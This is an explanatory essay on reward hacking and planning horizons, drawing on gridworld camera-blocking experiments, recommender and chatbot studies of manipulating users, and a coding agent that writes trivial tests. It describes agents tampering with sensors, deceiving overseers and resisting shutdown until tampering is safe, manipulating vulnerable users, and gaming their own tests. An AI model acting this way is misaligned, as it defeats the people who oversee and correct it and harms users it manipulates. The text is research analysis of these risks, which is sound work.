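Farquhar and colleagues tested sensor tampering in a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, based on Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015). In most runs the grid has four rows and four columns, with an agent, two boxes, and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps and ends early if the camera detects a box entering the hole.

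The designers want exactly one box in the hole. Their intended reward is +1 for the first box and −1 for each one after it, but the agent receives only the observed reward. If the agent leaves one box in the bottom row, that box blocks the camera's view of the hole, so the agent can push the other box in without ending the episode. The agent can then push in the blocking box. The camera may see this one, but by then there is no more reward to collect. The observed reward is 2 points minus the step penalties, and the intended reward is 0.

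Blocking the camera in this experiment disables a stop signal, so the episode continues and the agent gets a second reward. The warehouse mirror, by contrast, inflates a count. Because the camera doesn't count anything or give any reward, the experiment is a test of sensor tampering in a broad sense and fits the definition of input tampering only loosely.

To see how the horizon matters, suppose the agent could either deliver one box honestly at step 5, or block the camera first and deliver the two boxes at steps 12 and 20. The table gives the total undiscounted reward within the first H steps.

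| Horizon H | Honest delivery | Blocked camera |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.80 |

With a horizon of four steps or fewer, the agent has no reason to prefer either route. Honest delivery is better with a horizon of 5 to 19 steps, and the hack is better from 20 steps onwards. The hack becomes worthwhile as soon as the horizon includes the second box, because that box adds a whole point and the 15 extra steps subtract only 0.15.

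Here the gain arrives all at once, whereas in the ten-step setup that doubled the reward per step, the agent recovered its losses one point at a time. A large enough step penalty would still make the hack a loss at any horizon. At 0.07 per step, the 15 extra steps would subtract 1.05 points, more than the second box adds.

The actual penalty in Camera Dropbox is too small to ever do this. Even a detour that took nearly the whole 50-step episode would add a penalty of less than half a point. An agent that counts reward over the full episode therefore always gains from the hack if it has time to finish it.

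### What happened as the horizon grew

Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimization horizon from 1 step to 50. For each horizon, they calculated the agent's behaviour with value iteration, which finds the best action in every state by working backwards from the end of the horizon. Each episode began from a random arrangement, so they recorded how often each behaviour occurred across the starting positions. They found the same three outcomes as in the hypothetical case: the agent failed to solve the task, delivered one box as intended, or blocked the camera and delivered both. Longer horizons made the hack more common.

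The agent also received an approval reward, an estimate of how promising its position was for someone who planned to deliver only one box. This reward is part of MONA, the training method the experiment was designed to test. With accurate estimates, a one-step agent did not learn the hack. When the researchers added random noise to the estimates, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking.

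They also removed the approval reward altogether. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, which is consistent with the table above, since nothing distinguishes the routes until the first box is within reach. But it avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval did.

Larger grids lengthened both the honest route and the hack, so the agent needed a longer horizon for either one, but the overall pattern stayed the same. A more informative variant made the hack harder to set up. It replaced the two solid boxes with four semi-translucent ones and required one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the agent needed, the longer its horizon could be without leading to the hack.

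If the agent needed a second box to block the camera, and moving it took six more steps, the deliveries would come at steps 18 and 26, while honest delivery would still come at step 5. The range of horizons that produce the intended behaviour would therefore grow from 5–19 steps to 5–25.

In a real environment, the designer doesn't know how long the setup takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate. The estimate depends on the length of the shortest exploit, which could be one that nobody has thought of.

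An agent whose planning horizon is shorter than the exploit might still carry it out, because it could complete part of the setup by accident, for example by pushing a box into the bottom row on its way somewhere else. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than a deliberate search for exploits, and unlikely in the real world, where long exploits that also look good to people are hard to find.

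Longer horizons don't always bring more reward, either. In a three-step problem that the same researchers constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose the best path and earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The order of outcomes in Camera Dropbox is plausible for many tasks but doesn't hold for all of them.

### Learning the hack by trial and error

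Value iteration starts with complete knowledge of how the gridworld works, so the sweep shows which behaviour is best at each horizon but not whether an agent that learns from experience would discover it. To find out, Farquhar and colleagues trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared ordinary training over the whole episode with one-step training that included accurate approval, averaging ten trials of each. Ordinary training produced agents that blocked the camera, while one-step training produced agents that delivered a single box.

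The researchers tested whether a short-sighted agent avoids the hack only because it never tries it. They started one-step training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the hack and began to deliver one box, after about as many training steps as it had needed to learn the task from scratch. Three runs gave similar results. The agent had plenty of experience with the hack, so lack of exploration can't explain why it stopped.

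The PPO runs covered only the two extremes, a single step and a whole episode. The evidence for a safe range in between comes from value iteration on very small grids. These results support the arithmetic well, because the behaviour changes with the horizon and the setup length as expected, but they don't show where the safe range lies for a robot or a coding agent.

### Reaching a payoff and finding it worth the wait

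Camera Dropbox uses a hard cut-off with no discounting. In the hypothetical case, a discount factor would give a different kind of threshold. Ignoring the step penalty, honest delivery at step 5 is worth γ⁴, and the two deliveries at steps 12 and 20 are worth γ¹¹ + γ¹⁹. Dividing by γ⁴ shows that the hack wins when

γ⁷ + γ¹⁵ > 1

which is true above about γ = 0.936, an effective horizon of about 16 steps. Including the step penalty raises the threshold to about 0.945, or 18 steps.

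An agent with an effective horizon of 16 steps would therefore begin a plan that yields its full reward only at step 20, while an agent with a hard cut-off at 16 steps would not. The gap widens if the second box is worth more. At 10 points, the break-even discount factor would fall to about 0.838, an effective horizon of only six steps, but an agent with a cut-off would still need to look 20 steps ahead.

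To choose a safe cut-off, a designer therefore has to know how long the quickest exploit takes. Choosing a safe discount factor also requires knowing how much reward the exploit yields.

A harder setup discourages tampering in both cases. Placing a second blocking box takes six more steps, which raises the break-even discount factor from 0.936 to about 0.959, as long as each delivery is still worth one point.

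### Why a far-sighted agent might wait

In Camera Dropbox, the agent disables the stop signal before it collects any reward. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a highly capable agent could treat human overseers the same way, and would behave well until it was ready to do so.

The argument begins with the fact that the computer that stores an agent's rewards is part of the world in which the agent acts. If the agent could control that computer, it could give itself the highest possible reward at every step. People who noticed would probably switch the agent off. An agent that maximizes its total reward over an unlimited future would then lose an enormous amount of reward, so its best policy would include preventing the shutdown. Until it had a workable plan for doing so, it would hide its intentions and gather power. *Asymptotically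 unambitious artificial general intelligence* (2020) describes the same sequence, in which the agent first neutralizes every intelligent threat, including people, and then intervenes in its own reward.

The agent postpones the tampering, but it can begin preparing at once. The wait is therefore consistent with the earlier result that a worthwhile setup is best done early. Waiting makes sense because tampering is riskier now than it will be later.

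A simple calculation shows how the horizon affects this choice. Suppose honest work earns 1 point per step and tampering earns 10. If the agent tampers now, there is a 10% chance after each step that somebody switches it off permanently. If it first works honestly for 100 steps, it can then tamper without any risk. Waiting is worth more when

(1 + 9γ¹⁰⁰)/(1−γ) > 10/(1 − 0.9γ)

This holds when γ is above about 0.977, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 44 steps. An agent with a shorter horizon tampers immediately, giving people a good chance of catching it, while one with a longer horizon works honestly for the first 100 steps, just as an agent that would never tamper does.

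A much longer wait hardly changes the threshold. An agent that has to wait 1,000 steps will do so when γ is above about 0.989, an effective horizon of about 91 steps. At that point, honest work alone is already worth as much as risky tampering. The agent sacrifices no reward by working honestly while it waits, so even the small discounted value of tampering later, about a hundredth of a point at the start of the wait, is enough to make waiting the better choice.

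The calculation leaves out the reward that the agent probably gives up by spending effort on gathering power. It also leaves out the chance that the developer replaces the agent before it is ready. If that chance is 1% at each step of the 100-step wait, the threshold rises from 0.977 to about 0.985, an effective horizon of about 65 steps. Frequent replacement therefore discourages waiting, though it can also encourage an agent to tamper sooner.

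### What the argument assumes

Bengio and colleagues rely on a result from Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, and describe its assumptions as mild. Cohen counts six of them in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. His conclusion applies to a sufficiently advanced agent that plans over the long term towards a goal in an unknown environment. He assigns a probability to each assumption and argues that the overall risk of existential catastrophe is above 35%. That figure is alarming, but it also leaves a large chance that one or more of the assumptions fail.

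One assumption is about what the agent concludes its reward depends on. Cohen uses a thought experiment to explain the problem in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. In the thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a computer reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could conclude that its reward depends on the number on the box, or on the number that reaches the camera. If the camera has always had a clear view, the two explanations fit the agent's past experience equally well.

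The agent could test which explanation is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. As Cohen and colleagues note, no observation can refute the idea that the reward signal itself was the goal. If the card works, the agent has learned how to get the maximum reward. Whether the test is worthwhile depends on the agent's planning horizon. Suppose the agent gives a 1% chance to the explanation that favours tampering, loses 1 point by running the test, and would raise its reward from 1 to 10 points per step from then on if the test succeeded. If the test carries no other risk, it is worthwhile when the discount factor γ is above about 0.917, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 12 steps. A far-sighted agent can therefore have reason to test an explanation it considers very unlikely.

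Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent with a deep understanding of computing and machine learning could work out that tampering would succeed, even if people watching for such tests during training had kept it from ever seeing this happen. They compare the agent to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish, grows up, and realizes that it can take the fish from the trainer's hand. The analogy illustrates how a change in ability can undo training, but not the more specific claim about waiting, because the bear doesn't hide its strength or plan for the trainer's response.

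The argument also assumes that the agent can overcome human control. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a plain-language version of the 2022 paper, states two conditions, that an agent can gain that much power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in direct competition. If either fails, tampering never becomes safe, and the agent must choose between honest work and risky tampering. Reliable human control would therefore make a long horizon a reason not to tamper. In the example above, the agent would prefer honest work at any effective horizon longer than about 91 steps.

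Bengio and colleagues assume that the agent adds up its rewards over an infinite future. An agent whose planning horizon ended before the wait was over would not include safe tampering in its plans. Cohen and colleagues list myopia among the possible remedies, although they have concerns about all the remedies they discuss, and the article in The Conversation raises the possibility of banning agents that plan over the long term. Real training often uses limited episodes, but how far those limits restrict a trained agent is a separate question. So is whether a trained agent aims at reward at all, since it could predict that tampering would increase its reward and still have no inclination to tamper.

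There is little experimental evidence that an agent would wait to tamper. In Camera Dropbox, the agent learned the hack from repeated episodes or calculated it from complete knowledge of the rules. It didn't have to infer that an untried form of tampering would work, and it had no overseer to deceive. Bengio and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which language models engaged in weak forms of reward tampering in engineered scenarios. This experiment is evidence that models can tamper when they have the opportunity, but not that they would pass up an early chance for a safer one later.

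## Changing the person or model who will judge later

Many systems get their reward from somebody's judgement, such as a click, a rating or a thumbs-up. An agent can then raise its future reward by changing the judge, much as the warehouse robot does by moving a mirror. The agent may lose approval during this setup, since the judge may at first dislike what it is doing.

People also differ from cameras because their standards change even when no one is trying to change them, and they welcome some of the changes. This makes it harder to say which changes count as tampering.

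### A decision model in which the judge can change

A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, has one fixed reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues replace that function with a family of reward functions and call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

The addition is a variable θ (theta), the judge's cognitive state. It covers anything about the person that affects how they score the agent, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and an action can change θ as well as the state of the world:

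(s, θ) and action a → (s′, θ′)

The same action can therefore get different scores from the same person at different times, and the designer has to choose which version of the person scores each step. A recommender that counts clicks as they happen uses the current version. Its return over H steps is

R_θ₁(s₁, a₁) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂) + … + R_θH(s_H, a_H)

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. The sum doesn't depend on why θ changed. An agent that maximizes the sum can alter the user's preferences just as it can alter other parts of the environment.

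### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. At first, Bob scores the content −100 and inaction 10. A single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further content +100 and inaction −100. If the system then does nothing for a step, he returns to his original outlook.

| Horizon H | Doing nothing throughout | Influencing Bob throughout |
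|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence becomes worthwhile at the third step. The general formula gives the same result. The setup takes one step and loses 110 points compared with doing nothing, and each later step gains 90, so H has to exceed 200/90, or about 2.2. The break-even discount factor is 110/200 = 0.55, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 2.2 steps. The two horizons are always equal when the setup takes a single step.

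A short planning horizon doesn't prevent this hack if someone else has already done the setup. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he arrives, a myopic system gets a reward of 100 for showing him more content and −100 for stopping, so it keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in a second example, in which Diana is lying on the couch, tired, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has started, she is full of energy and wants the nudges. Influence is again worthwhile from the third step, but many people who would object to what happens to Bob would be happy with what happens to Diana. Others would call it paternalistic. The calculation shows the horizon at which influence becomes worthwhile, but whether that influence is a reward hack depends on what the designer, or perhaps Diana, would want.

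An AI can also influence people without persuading them. The same paper describes a kitchen game in which a robot and a person make soup together. Each soup takes three onions and one plate and is worth 25 points. The person also gets up to one point for each onion or plate they deliver, depending on how much they enjoy delivering that item, and they come to enjoy whatever they do more of. Somebody who enjoys delivering only onions gets three of these extra points per soup, compared with one for somebody who enjoys delivering only plates. The robot therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and starts carrying onions.

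Suppose the robot's blocking turns a plate-lover completely into an onion-lover but makes the team lose one soup, worth 26 points to a plate-lover. Each later soup is worth two points more, so the team needs 13 of them to make up the loss. The robot therefore gains nothing by blocking in a game with time for 14 soups or fewer.

### Whose verdict counts

Setup carries a penalty in Bob's case only because the original Bob scores the first exposure. If Bob instead scores the whole interaction at the end, the converted Bob gives that exposure +100 rather than −100. Influencing him then earns 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing, even with a horizon of one step.

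Carroll and colleagues call this rule final reward. They consider it similar to the usual way of training language models from human feedback, in which people compare finished answers. An answer that persuades or flatters its reader has already had its effect by the time the reader rates it. Shortening the horizon to one answer doesn't prevent this, because the agent gives up no reward to influence the reader.

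The opposite rule, initial reward, scores everything by the original Bob's preferences. Influence then scores −100 at every step, so it is never worthwhile. Developers roughly follow this rule when they train a reward model (a program that predicts a person's ratings) once and then optimize an agent against it, because the reward model stays the same whatever the agent does to the person.

But initial reward can also go wrong. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist when he gave his ratings, the agent has an incentive to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changes his mind. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although poetry would make him miserable. An agent that maximizes his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though Derek would score every step −10 once he was a poet.

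Retraining the reward model on new ratings doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because users whose preferences the agent has changed will give ratings that reflect their new preferences. By changing its users, an agent can therefore change the model that judges it. The agent benefits from that change only after the retraining, so it has a reason to aim for it only if its planning horizon extends past that point.

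Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose evaluation should count, and find that each one either leaves some incentive for undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. Their examples are deliberately simple, but they are enough to show that none of the eight rules is both safe and useful everywhere.

### When a long enough horizon guarantees influence

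Bob's case depends on particular numbers. Theorem 1 of the same paper, mentioned in the break-even calculation, gives a general condition for real-time reward. It uses the long-run average reward of a policy π that starts in state s with a judge in cognitive state θ:

r̄(π, s, θ) = the limit, as h grows, of (total reward over the first h steps)/h

Write s₀ and θ₀ for the start of the task, and s′ and θ′ for the situation immediately after the agent has changed the judge. Suppose some policy π satisfies

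r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never makes the change, and ε is a margin that can be as small as one likes. Then, for every sufficiently long horizon, all the policies that maximize real-time reward change the judge.

In a finite problem without randomness, any fixed policy ends up repeating a cycle, so these averages always exist. The extra reward after the change eventually outweighs the loss from reaching it, but this can take a long time. If the agent loses 50 points reaching the change and then gains an extra 0.01 per step, it needs 5,000 steps after the change to break even.

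The theorem requires a finite problem without randomness, a judge with only two possible reward functions, an action available to the agent that switches the judge from one to the other, and no way to switch back. For people, the permanence of the change is the hardest assumption to accept. Bob violates it because he recovers whenever the system leaves him alone, so only the direct calculation shows that influencing him pays. How long a change of mind lasts can matter as much as how much reward it brings. If Bob instead recovered by himself one step after each conversion, whatever the system showed him, each conversion would earn −100 and then +100. That total of 0 over two steps is less than the 20 for doing nothing, so influencing him would not be worthwhile at any horizon. If he stayed converted for two further steps instead of one, the system would earn 100 over three steps, compared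 with 30 for doing nothing, and influence would pay again.

### Why researchers recommend both short and long horizons

Researchers have given conflicting advice about planning horizons. Krueger and colleagues argued in 2020 for keeping systems myopic so that they have no incentive to influence people. Papers led by Everitt in 2021 and Farquhar in 2022 gave examples of systems that have this incentive even with a one-step horizon. In a 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender, M. Chen suggested that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

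Two of them appeared in the break-even calculation. A longer horizon gives an agent time to complete more kinds of influence, and it gives the influence time to make up for what the agent gave up to gain it, as with Bob from the third step onwards.

A system with a longer horizon also accounts for delayed damage. The paper's example is clickbait, a headline that promises more than the article delivers. Clickbait gets more engagement than ordinary news at first, but the user becomes disillusioned and engages less with everything afterwards. A one-step recommender counts only the click, so it chooses clickbait.

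Some invented numbers show where the choice changes. Let news earn 1 point per item, let clickbait earn 2 points from a user who still trusts the platform, and let a disillusioned user yield only 0.2 points per item from then on. One piece of clickbait gains 1 point immediately and loses 0.8 at every later step, so with discounting it pays when

1 > 0.8γ/(1−γ)

This is true when γ is below about 0.556, an effective horizon of 2.25 steps. A more far-sighted recommender sticks to news.

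The problem never disappears completely when sessions have a fixed length. The best policy in the paper's example is to show news until the last step and then clickbait, because the training algorithm doesn't count the user's disappointment after the session ends. A longer session has more news but still ends with clickbait. A recommender that always looks at least two steps ahead never shows the clickbait, like the agent in the break-even calculation that stayed forever.

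Suppose one platform could exploit its users in both ways, with Bob's numbers for conspiracy content and the numbers above for clickbait. Conspiracy content is worthwhile for the platform when γ is above 0.55, and clickbait is worthwhile when γ is below 0.556. No discount factor removes both incentives, and the platform has both when γ is between 0.55 and 0.556. If disillusioned users stopped clicking altogether, clickbait would be worthwhile only below 0.5, so there would be a safe range from 0.5 to 0.55. A safe range exists only when the threshold for the quick exploit is lower than the threshold for the slow one, and a designer would have to know both thresholds to use it.

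According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tested a longer horizon as a remedy for clickbait, and it worked. They warn that the same change could make it worthwhile for a recommender to encourage addictive use, which takes longer to develop and keeps producing reward. This case is hypothetical, and they leave open whether real recommenders learn such harmful long-term strategies.

Each piece of advice applies to a different kind of influence. A short horizon deters influence that takes time to increase reward, and a long one deters influence that backfires later. Neither deters influence that increases reward immediately and keeps doing so.

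### Recommenders with simulated users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of the planning horizon most directly, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They simulated users, representing each user's taste and each item of content as a direction on a circle. Engagement is highest when the two directions match and negative when they are opposite.

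The simulated users start with tastes around 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 270 degrees choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Tastes near 80 degrees also make users more predictable, but less so, and users who receive a random feed mostly drift towards 80. Users shift their tastes towards what they expect the feed to satisfy, and they base this expectation on what it has just shown them. A recommender can therefore move a user's tastes by showing a lot of one kind of content.

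The researchers trained two recommenders with the same algorithm and reward, one with γ = 0 and the other with γ = 0.99. They then used three methods to score the items users chose, averaging the totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Tastes used for scoring | γ = 0 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The tastes a random feed would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 |

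The far-sighted recommender got 31% more engagement than the one with a shorter horizon, and it drove users away from their initial tastes and into one small region of the circle. Their eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by those initial tastes. Both runs used the same reward, so the difference comes from the horizon.

The myopic recommender also moved its users in the same direction, though much less. It had no incentive to sacrifice engagement now for engagement later, so this movement was a side effect of showing people what engaged them at the time. Setting γ to zero removes the incentive for a delayed exploit but can't prevent such side effects.

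Carroll and colleagues then added the other two scores in the table to the engagement reward, with equal weight, and retrained both recommenders.

| Tastes used for scoring | γ = 0, new reward | γ = 0.99, new reward |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tastes at the time (engagement) | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial tastes | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| The tastes a random feed would have produced | 3.10 | 4.57 |

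With the new reward, the far-sighted recommender did better than the myopic one when judged by users' initial tastes, though it gave up some engagement to do so. The longer horizon made the recommender better at getting whatever the reward measured. This was harmful when the reward was engagement alone and helpful when the reward also penalized changing users' tastes, which counts against treating long horizons as dangerous in themselves.

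The experiment has limits. The researchers designed the setting so that a far-sighted recommender would gain from moving people, and they modeled users as points on a circle, which is simpler than real users. They also tested only two values of γ, which is too few to show where the break-even point lies.

The setup steps are easier to see in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021). Its recommender makes 30 political recommendations to a simulated user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns reward when the user clicks. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the rest. Seeing right-wing items gradually polarizes this user, raising the chance of a click on left-wing items to at most 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on social media studies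 in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

They trained the recommender with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns from experience how much future reward each action leads to, and tested it on five types of user for 10,000 episodes each. With left-wing users, it began by showing mostly centrist and left-wing items, which revealed the user's type. It then showed mainly right-wing items, although these got few clicks. Once the user was more polarized, it could recommend left-wing items more successfully. It exploited every type of user except the centrist, who has no opposing side in this model.

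The break-even formula shows why a setup that loses so many clicks can still be worthwhile. With the strongly left-wing user, each setup step loses 0.3 expected clicks, and each step after full polarization gains up to 0.35. If the recommender counts all 30 steps equally, it can use up to 16 of them for setup and still gain clicks overall. For a moderately left-wing user, who starts by clicking on 30% of left-wing items, the limit is 20 setup steps. Moderates are better targets because the recommender loses fewer clicks while polarizing them and can gain more afterwards.

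Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with one that chose at random and one that tried sources at random for ten steps and then kept to the most successful. Their results show that a standard algorithm can discover and carry out a setup that sacrifices reward at first. They didn't vary the horizon or the rewards, so the results don't show that the algorithm would stop doing this with a shorter horizon. An experiment could test the formula's prediction that, if polarizing the strongly left-wing user took eight steps, the exploit would increase total reward only in episodes of 15 recommendations or more.

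They also argue that this behaviour differs from tampering with a reward function. The program that computes the reward still receives a correct count of the clicks and gives the same reward for each one. The change is in the user, who is part of the environment. This matters for prevention because several remedies for altered reward functions assume that the agent's actions can't affect the person's real preferences. One remedy that could still work is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a fixed model of the user predicts. But a user who became interested in politics independently would then keep getting recommendations based on old tastes. The distinction doesn't affect the break-even calculation, since an extra click is worth the same whether it comes from an altered program or an altered person.

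### Language models trained on users' ratings

Chatbots trained on their users' ratings could learn to change their judges in the same way. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways of getting good ratings, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behave appropriately with everyone else.

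Having few vulnerable users therefore offers little protection against manipulation. Suppose a manipulative reply gains one point with a vulnerable user and loses one point with anyone else. If the model manipulates everyone, it loses 0.96 points per user on average. If it manipulates only the vulnerable 2%, it gains 0.02 points per user on average. Finding out who is vulnerable can itself be a setup step, like the opening phase of the political recommender, but it may take no extra effort if users reveal their vulnerability in ordinary conversation. Targeting also makes the behaviour harder to detect, since an auditor who sampled 20 random users would have about a two in three chance of finding no vulnerable users.

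These findings concern the source of the reward and the mix of users, so they don't isolate the effect of the horizon. A manipulative reply that gets an immediate thumbs-up is a single-step hack, whereas in a delayed exploit the model would accept worse ratings early in a conversation to get better ones later. To test for this, researchers could train the same model twice on the same ratings. The first run would credit each reply only with its own rating, and the second would also credit it with all later ratings in the conversation. If the horizon matters here as it did for the simulated recommenders, only the second model should learn to sacrifice early ratings.

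## Weakening later tests

Programmers often ask a coding agent to write tests as well as a program. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. If somebody then judges the program by those tests, the agent has written part of its own evaluation. It can raise its later score by making the tests easy, without having to block a sensor or change anyone's mind.

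In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) group test rewriting with tampering with logs and cameras, because in each case the model alters the tools people use to oversee it. They expect models to reach this class of exploit as they become more capable. Rewriting someone else's test usually breaks a rule, but an agent that writes a weak test of its own may be doing exactly what it was told, and even a lightweight model can learn to write one.

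### Ten tests and a program

Farquhar and colleagues reduced the situation to two steps. Their agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast Google language model. In the first step, it read a short programming problem, such as deciding whether a triangle has two equal sides, and wrote ten tests. In the second, it saw the problem and its tests, and wrote a program. Its reward for the program depended mainly on the share of the ten tests the program passed.

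A fixed copy of the same model gave each test 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 if neither was, then averaged the points. It ignored how much of the problem the tests covered, so ten copies of one correct test could get full marks. The researchers left this gap on purpose, to represent an overseer who can check only part of the work and relies on the agent for the rest. They also multiplied the reward for the tests by 0.1, which made the program's score far more important.

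To find out whether the programs really worked, the researchers ran them on separate, held-out tests that the agent never saw.

The prompt told Gemini that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. Because Gemini had already trained a lot on similar problems, this deliberately poor start left room for improvement. The researchers think the prompt subtly affects what the model explores. But they report that ordinary reinforcement learning led to the same exploit without it, so the prompt doesn't explain the result.

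At first the tests were mostly correct but rather narrow, and the programs contained obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem asked for the smaller. After 300 to 400 training updates to the model, the programs were better but the tests were still narrow. For example, in a problem about capitalizing letters in each word of a string, every test input was a single word or an empty string.

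After about 500 training steps, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times and then an incorrect program that passed it. For a list-sorting problem, the test used a list that was already in order. Later in training, the programs returned a constant.

On average across ten training runs with different random seeds, the observed reward rose to a high level while scores on the held-out tests fell. A myopic version trained on the same scores earned less observed reward but wrote programs that worked better.

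Narrow tests appeared before trivial ones, which suggests why training found this exploit so easily. Even a slightly narrower set of tests hides a few mistakes, so each small change can bring a little more reward. A robot pushing a mirror, by contrast, gains nothing until the mirror is all the way in place. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a few transcripts, and the researchers didn't test it directly.

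### What the agent gives up

Let q be the part of the test-quality score that the agent gives up by writing weak tests, and let G be the resulting gain in its code score. The loss comes one step before the gain, so weak tests are worthwhile when

γG > 0.1q

which gives a break-even discount factor of

γ* = 0.1q/G

Suppose the agent gives up the whole test-quality score, so q = 1, and gains half a point on the program. The setup lowers its reward by 0.1, so the exploit is worthwhile for any γ above 0.2, which corresponds to an effective horizon of only 1.25 steps. The net gain is 0.15 at γ = 0.5 and 0.35 at γ = 0.9.

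The agent in the experiment needed to give up less than that. The table shows the break-even γ for three levels of test quality and three possible gains.

| Tests the agent writes | G = 0.2 | G = 0.5 | G = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid and incorrect (q = 1) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Valid but incorrect (q = 0.7) | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Correct but trivial (q = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is the case from the break-even calculation where the setup sacrifices no immediate reward, so any γ above zero favours the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues give no discount factor for this run, but it hardly affects the result, because the payoff comes one step after the setup and a modest discount reduces it only slightly.

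Giving the tests more weight wouldn't have been enough by itself. If the test score had counted as much as the code score, an agent that gave up its whole test score would have lost 1 point to gain 0.5, which no discount factor could have made worthwhile. But an agent that wrote ten copies of a correct test would still have lost nothing.

The reward for the program also included a penalty of 0.002 per character, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as small. For typical answers the penalty came to between 0.2 and 1.0, and a penalty of 1.0 cancels the whole score for passing the tests. An honest 250-character program that passes ten thorough tests would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while a 50-character program that passes ten trivial tests would score 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Even an agent that could have solved the problem perfectly therefore gains 0.4 by setting weak tests. The researchers think the length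 penalty probably made the exploit stronger.

Even with thorough tests, the agent could have cheated in a single step by storing the expected answers in its program. But storing ten different answers takes more characters than storing one, so the length penalty gave the agent a reason to weaken the tests first.

In a longer project, the same tests might judge many later programs. Reusing the tests barely changes which agents have an incentive to weaken them, but it makes that incentive far stronger. If the agent gives up 0.1 once and then gains 0.5 at every later step, the break-even γ falls only from 0.2 to 0.167. At γ = 0.99, however, the net gain rises from about 0.4 for a single program to about 49 for an endless series of them.

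The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can find a weakness of this kind. It doesn't show how often such weaknesses occur in real training, because the researchers built this one in.

### How much a weak test can hide

The gain of half a point was an assumption. *SpecBench* gives some idea of how large the gain could be on realistic software, although its agents don't write the tests that judge them. Each of its 30 tasks comes with a written specification and a set of visible tests, which mostly check one feature at a time. A hidden set checks whether the same features work together. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates:

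gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

On one database task, a program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It could handle each kind of query separately but failed when a single query combined them. If the agent could have chosen which of the two sets to be graded on, choosing the visible tests would have raised the same program's score by 0.65. With the reward weights from the test-writing experiment, the break-even γ would be about 0.15, even if the agent lost its whole test-quality score.

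The worst gaps mentioned earlier, 21 points on the shorter tasks and 100 on the longest, can be read the same way. A 100-point gap means a program passed all the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Such gaps may not always be reward hacking, though. When the researchers inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Much more often, the agent had built features that worked separately but not together, or had missed unusual cases. The researchers also tested a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The difference came almost entirely from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The tests used during its development contained only valid programs, so they could not reveal this problem.

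Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task. An agent can therefore fail the hidden tests either because it had no incentive to do the work or because it couldn't do it.

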